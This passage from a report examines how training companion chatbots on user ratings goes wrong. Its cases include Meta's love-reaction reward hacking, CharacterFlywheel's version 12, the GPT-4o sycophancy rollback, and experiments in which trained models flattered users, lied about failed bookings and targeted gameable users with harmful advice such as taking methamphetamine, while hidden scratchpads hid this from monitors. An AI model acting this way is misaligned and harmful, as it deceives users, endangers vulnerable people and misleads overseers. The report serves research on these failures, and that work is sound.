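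Meta describes the loss of helpfulness as 4% for the smaller weight and 16% for the larger. Those percentages mean little because a reward model's score has no natural zero, but the scores fall as the weight on love rises. Both love-trained versions also broke the rules more often on the test prompts. This safety result is harder to interpret, because tripling the love weight made no further difference and the team gives no margin of error. The result is a weak basis for the paper's claim that the method maintained safety.

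The chatbot learned to say goodbye because users often leave a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to get a heart, though the user had usually already decided to leave. The reward model only predicts whether a message will get a heart, so it can't distinguish a farewell that pleased the user from one that happened to come at the end. Training made farewells more common, even when users weren't leaving. One user greeted the chatbot and was told that it had been nice chatting. Another typed gibberish several times and got a goodbye each time. The love-trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

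Even if every extra "bye" message had really earned hearts at twice the average rate, the goodbyes would explain only about 7% of the gain in hearts in the most heavily trained version. Most of the rest probably came from its tone, which became more cheerful, with more exclamation marks. The largest gains were in role-play, relationship support and companionship. These are also the main uses of a companion app, so a love reward could well have a larger effect there than in a general assistant.

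Han and colleagues call the goodbyes reward hacking. Whether they count as over-optimisation depends on what the score was meant to measure. In the most heavily trained version, the predicted rate of love reactions rose by 33% and the actual rate by 28%, so the reward model still predicted them rather well. But Meta used love reactions as a proxy for satisfaction, and they were a partly wrong signal of it from the start. A more accurate reward model would still have learned the association between love reactions and farewells. The researchers suggest optimising for love reactions only among replies that are already helpful enough, instead of adding the scores together. An app that rewarded long sessions would discourage goodbyes, and some companion chatbots do resist them.

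### CharacterFlywheel

*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta trained the AI characters that users create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The stated goal was to increase engagement. The team built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025, seven of them before the public launch in July 2024.

Each version went through a similar cycle. Once the product was public, Meta sampled recent conversations, removed those that failed safety and privacy checks, and capped each character at 3% of the data so that a few popular ones wouldn't dominate. Annotators read the character's description and the conversation, picked the more engaging of two replies, and rewrote bad ones. Meta trained preference models on these choices. It also trained user-signal models to predict, for example, whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes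 of a reply or give it a thumbs up.

The chatbot started as Llama 3.1, Meta's open model with 70 billion parameters. The team fine-tuned it on high-scoring replies, used DPO for urgent fixes to style and safety, and finished with reinforcement learning. After the launch, a seven-day A/B test compared each new version with the one in use. Engagement breadth was the average share of periods in which a user was active. Engagement depth was the average amount of activity among users who were active at all. Depth, like XiaoIce's conversation turns per session, can rise when casual users leave, but breadth would then fall.

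Seven of the eight versions deployed after the launch raised both breadth and depth. The largest gains were 8.8% for breadth and 19.4% for depth. The share of replies that violated the character's instructions, as judged by a language model, also fell from 26.6% in version 2 to 5.8% in version 8.

Unlike Han's team, Nie and colleagues decided against using user signals as a direct target for reinforcement learning. They had found the same bias towards endings, because users tend to give a thumbs up when the chatbot thanks them and wishes them good night. Users also gave the thumbs up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the signal favoured wordy answers over questions. The team used only the predictions of whether a user would continue the conversation or give a thumbs up, and only to help rank candidate replies for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning relied mainly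 on the annotators' preferences. This made the target less prone to those biases, but the annotators were still choosing the more engaging reply.

### Version 12

Before deploying a new version, Meta checks how often its reward models score the new replies higher than the old ones for the same prompts. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of these comparisons on user traffic. Version 12 won 70.7%, which looked like the best result so far, but it won only 43.7% on internal traffic from staff and contractors. When Meta gave version 12 to users, engagement breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

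Nie and colleagues concluded that training had led version 12 to produce replies that the reward model couldn't score reliably. Their other data make this plausible. A preference model trained on data up to September 2024 agreed with annotators in 61% of comparisons from live chats in its latest batch. Agreement fell to between 50% and 51% on the next three batches, which is about chance and too fast a decline for the score to support much optimisation.

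Emoji use also spiked in versions 11 and 12, and the team attributed version 12's poor result in part to its aggressive use of them. But version 11 had raised depth by 18.2%, so heavy emoji use can't be the whole explanation. Emojis can also spread without the reward model scoring them higher. In a separate experiment, the team hid emojis from the reward model, and the average number per reply still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps because the chatbot was copying them from earlier in the conversation.

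After version 12, Meta decided to keep the reward model's win rate below 65%, ideally around 60%, and to treat a large gap between user and internal traffic as a warning. Versions 13 to 15 followed this rule, and engagement rose again. The rule is sensible, but the evidence for it is one clear failure and a handful of successes, and Meta changed its annotation guidelines and data at the same time. A product with different users or a better reward model might need a different limit.

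The ceiling applies to each version's lead over the one before, so it doesn't limit the total change. Each version starts again from Llama 3.1, which resembles the approach that worked best for Wolf and colleagues. However, the fine-tuning data include high-scoring replies from Meta's recent models, so a habit could still pass to the next version. During reinforcement learning, the reference model is a moving average of the starting model and later ones. In the boundary-crossing example, if the reference moved halfway towards the newest model after each round, measured in log odds, the share would reach about 11% after four rounds. It would rise more slowly than in the case that reached 35.5%, but it would keep rising.

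### What Meta's checks can catch

CharacterFlywheel has safety checks that don't depend on engagement. Classifiers examine characters when users create or change them, and the system rejects any character that fails a required rule. Staff review uncertain cases and reported characters. During a conversation, the system blocks prompts and replies that it classes as unsafe. Meta deploys a new version only after automated tests and red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour. Filtering unsafe conversations out of the training data should also keep the chatbot from learning from those the classifiers recognise.

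It's hard to judge how well this works. The main measures Nie and colleagues list for tracking replies include false refusals (refusing a harmless request), preachy tone, positive sentiment and emojis, but not compliance with harmful requests. False refusals on user traffic fell from over 20% to under 5%, and preachiness fell as well. Users probably welcome both changes, but a chatbot that had become too willing to comply would show the same improvement.

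The 65% ceiling is meant to catch a predicted score that rises while engagement doesn't. It doesn't measure how users are doing. Suppose version 12 had won 60% of comparisons and raised depth by 10% because its characters made people feel guilty about leaving. Unless a safety check caught the guilt-tripping, Meta would have counted that version as a success and used its conversations to train the next one. Han and colleagues' experiment shows the same problem with real data. Hearts rose by 28%, as the reward model had predicted, and the researchers found the misplaced goodbyes by examining the replies.

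A persona can also change a great deal without the win rate reaching the ceiling. In the example where boundary-crossing replies rise from 1% to 35.5%, suppose the reward model always prefers a boundary-crossing reply to an ordinary one and is otherwise evenly split. Each new version then wins 50.8%, 52.1%, 55.0% and 59.3% of comparisons with the previous one over the four rounds, all below even the 60% ideal. The fourth version would win 67.3% of comparisons with the original, which is above the ceiling, but Meta's published win rates after launch compare each version with the previous one.

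## When users approve of replies that harm them

Even an accurate reward model can't help when people give a thumbs up to replies that harm them. Most research on this problem concerns sycophancy, which means agreeing with, flattering or validating the user at the expense of the truth or the user's interests.

### Sycophancy, warmth and tact

Suppose a user tells her companion chatbot that she shouted at her sister for being late and now feels awful. "That sounds like a miserable evening" is a warm reply. Suggesting that she phone her sister tomorrow, without dwelling on who was at fault, is tactful. If the sister had also taken the user's car without asking, "you had every reason to be angry" might be true. "You did nothing wrong" is sycophantic if nothing in the conversation supports it and the only reason to say it is that she would like to hear it.

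A compliment that is sycophantic in one conversation can be fair in another, so a developer can't find sycophancy by searching for compliments. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) avoids this problem by using only messages in which the user reveals a false belief and measuring how likely the model is to endorse it. This measure is precise, but it requires a question with a known answer, so it can't be used for questions like "was I wrong to shout?"

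Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, study social sycophancy, which is excessive affirmation of users' actions, perspectives or self-image. In one example, a user says "I think I did something wrong" and the model replies "You did what's right for you", which flatters the user even though it contradicts them. The team judges how much affirmation is excessive by comparing models with people. Their measure therefore suits conversations on companion apps, but it depends on whose opinions the researchers use for comparison.

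An enthusiastic manner is only a weak sign of sycophancy. The questionnaire in *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) rates chatbots on uncritical agreement, obsequiousness and excitement. In that study, people rated deliberately sycophantic chatbots about two standard deviations higher than the others on agreement and obsequiousness, but less than half a standard deviation higher on excitement. Cheng's team tested tone separately by giving people affirming replies in either a warm, human style or a neutral, machine-like one. The style made no detectable difference to how strongly readers felt they were in the right or how willing they were to make amends. So making a companion chatbot colder probably would not make it less sycophantic.

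### From approval to harm

The worry about training on ratings can be set out as an argument:

1. Users rate agreeable replies higher.
2. Some of those replies leave users worse off.
3. Training on ratings makes highly rated replies more common.
4. The harm therefore grows, unless some other signal in the training opposes it.

Each step could fail. Users might dislike flattery or enjoy it without harm, and a developer might already have a strong enough opposing signal, as OpenAI thought it did until April 2025.

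### The GPT-4o update

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, its general-purpose assistant, which about 500 million people were using each week. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and published two explanations.

OpenAI's shorter report, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The company had tried to make the model's default personality more intuitive without fully considering how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives a more complicated account. OpenAI trains its models by reinforcement learning on several reward signals at once, including correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The GPT‑4o update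 combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of these changes added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

Each of these changes had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It wrote that user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the shift. Memory made sycophancy worse in some conversations, though the company had no evidence of a general effect.

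A hypothetical example shows how that could happen. Suppose the reference model is candid half the time and flattering half the time, the KL penalty $\beta$ is 0.1, and the combined reward scores candid replies 0.3 points higher. The trained model then flatters 5% of the time. A change that reduces that lead by 0.2 points raises the rate to 27%. Two such changes together put flattery 0.1 points ahead, and the model flatters 73% of the time. A developer who tested each change separately would see a rate of 27% both times, but not the 73% that the two produce together.

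OpenAI's offline evaluations, which run a model on prepared questions before release, generally looked good, and users in a small A/B test seemed to like the combined model. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching emotional reliance and chatbots that mirror their users, but this work wasn't yet part of the release process. Some of the staff who try out each model by hand said its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style and didn't name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI released the model because of the favourable test results, despite these staff members' concerns, and later called this the wrong decision.

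The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places in the model's context. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction when using feedback, and to let users choose among personalities. It said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process and announce even subtle updates. It also promised to block a release over problems of behaviour or personality, even if the A/B results were good and the evidence against the model was only qualitative. This last promise is probably the most useful, because it would have given more weight to the testers' unease. A proposed "alpha" phase, in which volunteers try a model early, may help less, because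 their approval is the same kind of evidence that misled the company in April.

These accounts don't show how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. OpenAI called its explanation an early assessment, and it didn't report how it weighted the rewards or any attempt to retrain the model without those ratings. The episode does show that a model can pass an A/B test because users like it, and its developer can still withdraw it days later.

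Evidence on OpenAI's later models is mildly encouraging. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), participants who didn't know which model they were using found GPT-5.2 slightly more useful and enjoyable than the older GPT-4o, and asked to use it again 5.6 percentage points more often. The paper attributes the improvement to something other than increased sycophancy. ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated* reports that when Cheng's study appeared in March 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic, which develops Claude, did not comment on it directly but pointed to their recent work on reducing sycophancy. The Indian Express' *Top AI chatbots endorsed harmful user behaviour in 51% of cases* reports that families have sued OpenAI and Google, alleging that prolonged conversations with chatbots contributed to relatives' suicides.

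### Do users prefer agreement?

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dilemma taken from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and others vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose dilemmas in which the forum had blamed the writer and GPT-4o had not. Each participant read a reply that either affirmed the writer's actions or disapproved of them. In the third experiment, participants recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table shows the effect of affirmation in points on a seven-point scale.

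| | Imagined dilemma, varying the tone | Imagined dilemma, varying the stated author | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of returning | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to make amends | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

People clearly preferred affirmation to disapproval, but the experiments had no neutral condition because the researchers found that people often read neutral replies as affirming. In one study in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people had short conversations with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then picked the one they would most want to continue with. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6% of them, compared with the third expected by chance. Those who picked it tended to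 say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* seems to contradict this, since its participants slightly disliked a chatbot that was more sycophantic than the baseline model. But the baseline was an ordinary commercial model, which is already quite agreeable. The results fit together if approval rises with agreement up to some point and then falls. The paper suggests that AI companies may already have tuned their models to the level that users like.

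Training on ratings would therefore push a chatbot towards the level of agreement that raters like best, not towards endless flattery. But that level could still be harmful. In Cheng's live experiment, the sycophantic chatbot affirmed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, and it still changed what people thought of their own conduct. A chatbot might also flatter only the minority of users who reward it, which its average level of agreement might not reveal.

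### Does agreement leave users worse off?

To measure how often chatbots affirm people when they shouldn't, Cheng's team tested 11 models, mostly from the generation of GPT-4o. On r/AmITheAsshole posts where the forum had blamed the writer, the models affirmed the writer's actions in 51% of cases. On statements describing harmful acts, such as forging a supervisor's signature, the average was 47%, but this excludes replies that neither affirmed nor objected. For the median model, only 1,432 of the 6,560 statements produced a reply that took a side. If each model answered every statement, about one reply in ten explicitly endorsed the harmful act.

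The study's best-known figure, that models affirm users 49% more often than humans do, is also ambiguous, because it could mean a relative increase or a difference in percentage points. On general requests for advice, humans affirmed users 39% of the time, and the study reports a rate 48% higher for models. The models' rate would be about 58% if the increase is relative, or 87% if it is in percentage points.

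The experiments are better evidence of an effect on users. People who had received affirmation felt more in the right and were less willing to make amends. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received affirmation apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of those who had received disapproval. Telling people that a reply came from an AI made them trust it less but didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

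The live chats show that agreement changed people's judgements about real conflicts, but it is harder to say whether it left them worse off. Nobody established who had been in the wrong, so some participants may have been right to stop apologising, whereas in the imagined dilemmas the forum at least thought that the writer should make amends. There was also no neutral condition, so we can't tell how much of the gap came from the sycophantic chatbot making people surer of themselves and how much from the other one making them doubt themselves. The researchers measured intentions straight after the conversation and didn't follow what happened to the relationships.

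In *Who's in Charge?*, Anthropic's Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harm in 1.5 million ordinary conversations on Claude.ai. They define a person as disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't really their own, or their actions conflict with their values. Classifiers rated each conversation's potential to push the user in any of these directions. In some cases Claude had confirmed elaborate stories of persecution. In others it had written every message a user sent to a romantic interest, including the emojis, and said how many hours to wait. Severe potential to distort beliefs was the most common severe rating, and it appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

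The team applied the same classifiers to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. For all three kinds of disempowerment, conversations with moderate or severe potential got a thumbs up more often than average. But the ratings applied to whole conversations, and the researchers couldn't see how users would have rated a better reply. A user who gives a thumbs up to a ready-made break-up message may just think it's well written.

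The team also looked for signs that harm had occurred. Users who seemed to have adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs up than average. Those who had acted against their own values, for instance by sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it, gave far fewer. This contrast is suggestive, but the method itself produces some of it. Remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" counted as signs of adopting a false belief, and a person about to press thumbs up might well say that. The signs of acting against one's values often included regret, which would make a thumbs up less likely.

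### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

Neither study followed the same people for long. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed people for four weeks. The researchers recruited 2,028 UK adults to talk with a version of Llama 3.1 for five to ten minutes every weekday. They used a steering vector, a fixed pattern added to the model's internal activations, to set how strongly it sought a relationship. At one extreme it was cold and formal, and at the other it joked, disclosed feelings and claimed to have lived experiences. The researchers gave each participant one of five settings at random and assigned them either personal or political topics.

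The trial tests whether early ratings predict later ones, but it doesn't test flattery, because relationship-seeking is closer to warmth than to sycophancy. In the first session, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth session the difference was only 4 points, partly because people had come to like the relationship-avoiding versions more. They never found the relationship-seeking versions more helpful. They also liked a moderately relationship-seeking chatbot better than an intense one, which matches the preference for moderation in the sycophancy studies.

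Attachment didn't fade in the same way. Sadness at the end of conversations averaged 6 points higher with the relationship-seeking versions, and it grew over the month, mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose access. People who had used these versions were also keener to seek AI companionship in future. Yet after four weeks, their emotional health, a combined measure of depression, anxiety and wellbeing, was no better or worse (a difference of 0.00 standard deviations, 95% interval −0.05 to 0.05). A combined measure of loneliness and social connection showed no clear difference either.

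Kirk and colleagues classify 23% of participants as showing signs of dependency, because they liked the chatbot less over the month while becoming sadder to part from it. Some people would fall into that group by chance, since ratings fluctuate, so comparing versions of the chatbot is more informative. About one more person in every 23 fell into the group with the relationship-seeking versions than with the others, a difference that only just reached statistical significance on a one-sided test.

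The trial is therefore better evidence that early ratings exaggerate a chatbot's lasting appeal than that a friendly chatbot harms people. A month of short, supervised conversations may also be too little to show how a companion chatbot affects someone who spends every evening with it.

### Does training spread it?

Training on ratings doesn't always increase sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues worked out exactly when it does. Let $p$ be the share of agreeing replies under the reference model, when the user has a false belief and every other reply corrects it. With the report's usual KL penalty, ideal training changes that share to

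$$p' = \frac{p\,m_A}{p\,m_A + (1-p)\,m_C}$$

Here $m_A$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the agreeing replies and $m_C$ is the same average over the correcting ones. Agreement becomes more common exactly when $m_A$ is larger than $m_C$. Because of the exponential, a few replies with very high scores can matter more than all the others.

Suppose a user shows a companion a bad poem. Half the reference model's replies are honest, and each scores 1 point. The other half praise the poem. Nine in ten of those are bland and score 0.5, while one in ten is gushing and scores 3, so praise averages only 0.75 points. With a strong penalty, $\beta = 4$, training reduces the share of praise from 50% to 49%. But with $\beta = 1$ the share rises to 56%, and with $\beta = 0.5$ it reaches 85%. A developer who checked only average scores, or trained only with a strong penalty, would wrongly conclude that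 the reward discouraged flattery.

When the penalty is strong enough, the direction of training depends on the average log-odds that raters choose an agreeing reply over a correcting one, so a few strong dislikes can outweigh many mild preferences. Suppose raters choose the agreeing reply 60% of the time in nine out of ten comparisons, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where agreement is plainly dangerous. The average is slightly negative, and training favours correction. If the people most alarmed by dangerous replies then delete the app, and those who remain choose the dangerous reply 20% of the time, the average turns positive and training favours agreement.

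The team tested how often publicly available reward models score agreement above correction, using factual questions to which a user had suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated and scored 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. As N grew, best-of-N selection made a chatbot more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest. In a separate comparison across all the questions, a model trained by reinforcement learning was more sycophantic than it had been before that training.

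The problem may be worse in companion apps than these tests suggest. On factual questions, there is some basis for a reward model to score a correction higher, but whether a user should forgive her sister has no verifiable answer. Users of these apps also rate the replies to their own messages, so they may not recognize a mistake that a reply repeats from their message. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that such ratings produce more sycophancy than ratings from independent annotators, but they haven't tested this.

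Sharma and colleagues tested a reward model from Anthropic's own training that was meant to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited disempowering answers and used the reward model to choose among up to 32 replies from Claude Sonnet 4.5. Choosing from more replies did not change the rate of disempowering ones much. The reward model had therefore not simply learned the bias in users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but it also would not counteract that bias if a developer added those ratings as another reward, as OpenAI did.

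### Is it paternalistic to overrule a rating?

Someone could accept all this evidence and still object to developers acting on it. The user who shouted at her sister has knowledge of her sister that a Reddit forum and Anthropic's classifiers lack. If she says that a reply helped, a company that decides otherwise is claiming to understand her life better than she does. Sharma and colleagues also argue that an AI that replaces a user's value judgements with its own risks disempowering the user, even if this is meant to help. They add that adults sometimes choose to defer to others, and that this needn't be harmful.

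Comfort also has value, even when it changes nothing else. The relationship-seeking chatbots in Kirk's trial improved people's mood at the time by about 2.5 points out of 100. Kirk and colleagues also cite earlier work linking AI companions to reduced loneliness and less suicidal thinking. Their null result doesn't refute this, because they studied the general population rather than people who were already lonely.

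Some users of agreeable chatbots have no wise friend they could realistically turn to instead. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people's use of chatbots for personal advice, includes a transgender participant who had found looking for affirmation elsewhere slow and disheartening, and had met transphobia even within the LGBTQ community. Other participants called chatbots pandering, and one warned that they might lead people into danger. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found the same split in online discussions of ChatGPT. Some users defended its validation as a recognised therapeutic technique, while others thought it encouraged people to cut off friends and family.

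One reply to the objection is that many users don't know what they are approving of. Participants in Cheng's experiments often described the sycophantic chatbot as "objective", "fair" or "honest". They thought they had received an outside opinion and rated it as one. A developer who discounts those ratings isn't overruling an informed choice. But a user who asks a companion to be her cheerleader before a job interview knows what she's getting, and the developer has little reason to interfere.

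Another reply is that a user's later judgement can differ from her first one. Some people in the Anthropic study sent the message that Claude had drafted, then said "it wasn't me" and wished they had listened to their own intuition. A developer could train on delayed judgements instead of instant ones. If people remain grateful for the comfort, the developer should keep providing it. This answers much of the charge of paternalism, because the standard still comes from the user.

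But users' later judgements are unreliable in some of the cases that matter most. Most of the Claude users who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still expressed belief in them rather than regret. If asked a month later, they might give another thumbs up. Someone who has left the app won't answer. Regret can be mistaken too, since an honest message that gets a cruel answer may still have been worth sending. And if the user never apologises, most of the harm may fall on her sister, who doesn't rate the chatbot.

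Long use may also change the standard by which users judge a chatbot. In Kirk's trial, four weeks with a relationship-seeking chatbot left people wanting more AI companionship. If the developer of a companion app asks users after a year whether they're glad they spent their evenings on it, the answers come from people whose wishes the app has helped to form. The developer then has to rely on a standard other than users' approval, such as whether a reply is true or whether it exposes somebody to serious danger. This again invites the charge of paternalism, though the charge is much weaker against a rule about false statements than against a rule about when to forgive one's sister.

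## How training can single out vulnerable users

Training on ratings can also produce a chatbot that gives most people sound advice and harms only the few who reward it for doing so. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained chatbots that did this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They call the general problem feedback gaming, which means winning good ratings by influencing or deceiving the rater instead of serving them. A gameable user is someone whose positive feedback a chatbot can win by harmful means. For example, a man trying to give up gambling is gameable on that subject if he gives a thumbs up when a chatbot tells him that one more night won't hurt, though he may still judge its recipes carefully.

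General sycophancy affects everyone who talks to the chatbot. With targeting, the chatbot mainly tries to win good feedback at the expense of users who are susceptible to this, and it identifies them from cues in the conversation or in stored notes. Ordinary personalisation uses the same cues for the user's benefit. For example, a companion chatbot is personalising when it skips pep talks for a user who hates them, but it is targeting a user when it drops its warnings about gambling because stored notes describe him as easily led.

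### Why targeting earns better ratings

Suppose 98% of users rate sound advice +1 and indulgence −1, while the other 2% do the reverse. The developer trains for the highest average rating.

| What the chatbot does | Average rating | Gameable users given harmful advice | All users given harmful advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives everyone sound advice | 0.96 | 0% | 0% |
| Indulges everyone | −0.96 | 100% | 100% |
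| Indulges only the gameable users | 1.00 | 100% | 2% |

In an A/B test, the third chatbot would look like a small improvement on the first. Its 2% harm rate could be mistaken for occasional errors, even though it gives harmful advice to every vulnerable user.

Even a gain of 0.04 points can change the model's behavior substantially. With the report's usual KL penalty, the best solution reweights the replies separately in each context, so it doesn't depend on how common the context is. If the reference model indulges gameable users 1% of the time and β is 0.25, the two-point gap in their ratings raises that to 97% in the best solution, whether they make up 2% of users or half of them. In practice, a rare group supplies fewer examples, so rarity can still delay the change.

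The chatbot also has to recognise these users. If a user has probability $q$ of being gameable, indulgence earns $2q - 1$ on average and sound advice earns $1 - 2q$, so indulgence earns more only when $q$ is above one half. If 2% of users are gameable, the chatbot needs a cue at least 49 times as common among them as among everyone else. If ordinary users hardly mind being indulged, so that indulging them loses 0.1 points instead of 2, a cue two and a half times as common is enough. The chatbot could therefore mildly flatter many ordinary users by mistake, but it would need a much clearer signal before encouraging someone to steal.

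### Training on simulated thumbs

Williams and Carroll's team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta that already had safety training. They generated about 128,000 opening situations. A second language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies from 1 to 10. The team treated the top-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs up and the bottom sixteenth as thumbs down, then trained the chatbot with Kahneman-Tversky Optimisation (KTO), a method that learns from good and bad examples without needing them in pairs. The retrained chatbot held new conversations, and the team repeated the cycle until the ratings levelled off.

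| Setting | The simulated user | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Described a temptation, such as drugs or theft, and wanted approval | To encourage it, sometimes with practical tips |
| Booking help | Wanted a ticket, hotel or table, and couldn't see that the booking tool had failed | To claim success or avoid mentioning the error |
| Advice on an action | Was unsure about doing something risky, such as starting to smoke | To leave out the risks, so that more users went ahead |
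| Political questions | Revealed a political leaning | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |

In the first experiments, every user was gameable. The original model behaved well except in some of its advice on risky actions, but within a few rounds of training it began giving harmful replies, which then grew more extreme. In one conversation, a pharmacist with a lottery habit wanted to take medicine from work and sell it. The trained model called her plan clever and assured her that nobody would notice. Training Google's Gemma-2 models, which have up to 27 billion parameters, also produced large increases in harmful behaviour.

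The researchers then mixed gameable and ordinary users in the therapy setting. The chatbot could read notes on each user, like the stored memory in a companion app. The notes implied that gameable users were gullible or dependent on the chatbot and that the others made their own decisions. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage their harmful behaviour while responding appropriately to the rest.

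Researchers tested a model trained on feedback from users, 10% of whom were gameable. They gave it two versions of a restaurant owner who was three days off methamphetamine and wondered whether a small dose would get him through the week. The model told him to take the drug when his notes described him as overly dependent on the chatbot's guidance, but suggested exercise and meditation when they described him as open to other ways of managing stress.

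The way the team chose training examples probably made targeting easier to learn. If the gameable 2% gave the lowest ratings whenever they received sound advice, they would supply almost a third of the thumbs-down examples. Real feedback may be skewed in the same direction, since people with strong reactions are more likely to leave ratings, but we can't tell from the experiment by how much.

### How much the chatbot needs to know

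Notes that describe a user as gullible nearly give the answer away, so Williams and colleagues tried other cues, with half the users gameable:

- In one version, the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot learned to target users who liked red, and it learned faster than it had from notes about gullibility. The researchers suggest that the word "gullible" may at first have made the safety-trained model more careful.
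- In another, the chatbot had no notes, and the opening messages gave only faint hints. It struggled to tell the groups apart from one message but managed easily over two turns.
- In a third, both groups opened with identical messages, so the chatbot had to work out who was gameable during the conversation. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with gameable users and 20% of those with the others.

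The colour result suggests that a chatbot can identify gameable users by any trait that reliably correlates with gameability, even one that no designer would think to check. But half the users in these experiments were gameable, so a cue had to be only slightly more common among them to be worth acting on. The experiments therefore don't show that a chatbot could use weak cues to pick out gameable users when they make up only 2% of the total.

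Paid annotators are harder to target than users. An annotator usually judges a conversation that someone else had, and the chatbot has no information about the annotator. The chatbot can still learn tricks that work on annotators in general, but it can't adapt them to one person. In a companion app, the rater is the user, and the chatbot may have months of that user's messages.

### The chatbot's stated reasons

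The team also asked the model trained with 10% gameable users to write out its reasoning in a hidden scratchpad before each reply. The model almost always justified the harmful advice as good for the user. For the restaurant owner, it wrote that methamphetamine was the only way to protect his income and that the chatbot should validate his beliefs "to keep him coming back to therapy". According to the user's notes in the most extreme test, thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill him. The model still recommended it in 19 of 20 replies.

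Williams and colleagues call this "RL-induced motivated reasoning", by analogy with people who build elaborate arguments for what they already want to do. The reasoning is weak evidence that the model intended to manipulate anyone. Its instructions were to keep asking why it wanted each goal until it reached the "root" of its motivation, which practically required it to produce an account of its motives. Other researchers have also found that a model's written reasoning can differ from how it reaches its answer. The result does show that developers can't count on step-by-step reasoning to make a model notice that its advice is harmful. A monitor that looked for openly malicious plans would miss most of these cases, because the scratchpads usually expressed concern for the user.

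### Why averages miss it

The researchers ran their trained models on two public tests of sycophancy and one of toxicity. Scores often barely changed, even for models trained entirely on gameable users, and the model trained with 2% gameable users scored no differently from the original. Harmful habits did sometimes carry over to new settings. For example, a model trained only to give advice on risky actions also lied about bookings. But the public tests used quiz questions, requests for comments on poems and arguments, and unfinished sentences, and none of them checked how the chatbot treats a dependent user facing a temptation.

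A test on ordinary conversations would include some vulnerable people, but the average result would still hide harm to them. Sharma and colleagues found signs of severe vulnerability in about one in 300 conversations on Claude.ai. If a chatbot gave harmful advice in every such conversation and in no others, its overall harm rate would be 0.33%. On a service with 100 million conversations a day, that would be more than 300,000 harmful conversations a day.

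In the Claude data, potential for disempowerment rose with the severity of the user's vulnerability. This could happen even if the model didn't target vulnerable users, because people in crisis ask about different things than other users do. Moderate or severe potential appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle and less than 1% of those about software development.

A test for targeting has to compare users who differ in as little else as possible. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, built pairs of customer messages that differ by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" and "Money is not an issue for me right now". They measured how much more an assistant's exploitation of vulnerable customers rose than its exploitation of the matched controls when the company gave it a sales goal. A developer could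 use the same calculation for feedback training:

$$\text{targeting} = (h_V^{\text{after}} - h_V^{\text{before}}) - (h_C^{\text{after}} - h_C^{\text{before}})$$

Here $h$ is the share of harmful replies, $V$ is the vulnerable users and $C$ is their matched controls. If training raises harmful replies from 1% to 97% for the vulnerable users and leaves the controls at 1%, the targeting effect is 96 points. If those vulnerable users are 2% of the population, the average harm rate rises by only about 2 points. A chatbot that became equally sycophantic towards everyone would have a targeting effect of zero. Choosing the pairs is difficult, because a developer who tested only for money trouble and distress would have missed the chatbot that targeted people who liked red.

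### Two safeguards that could backfire

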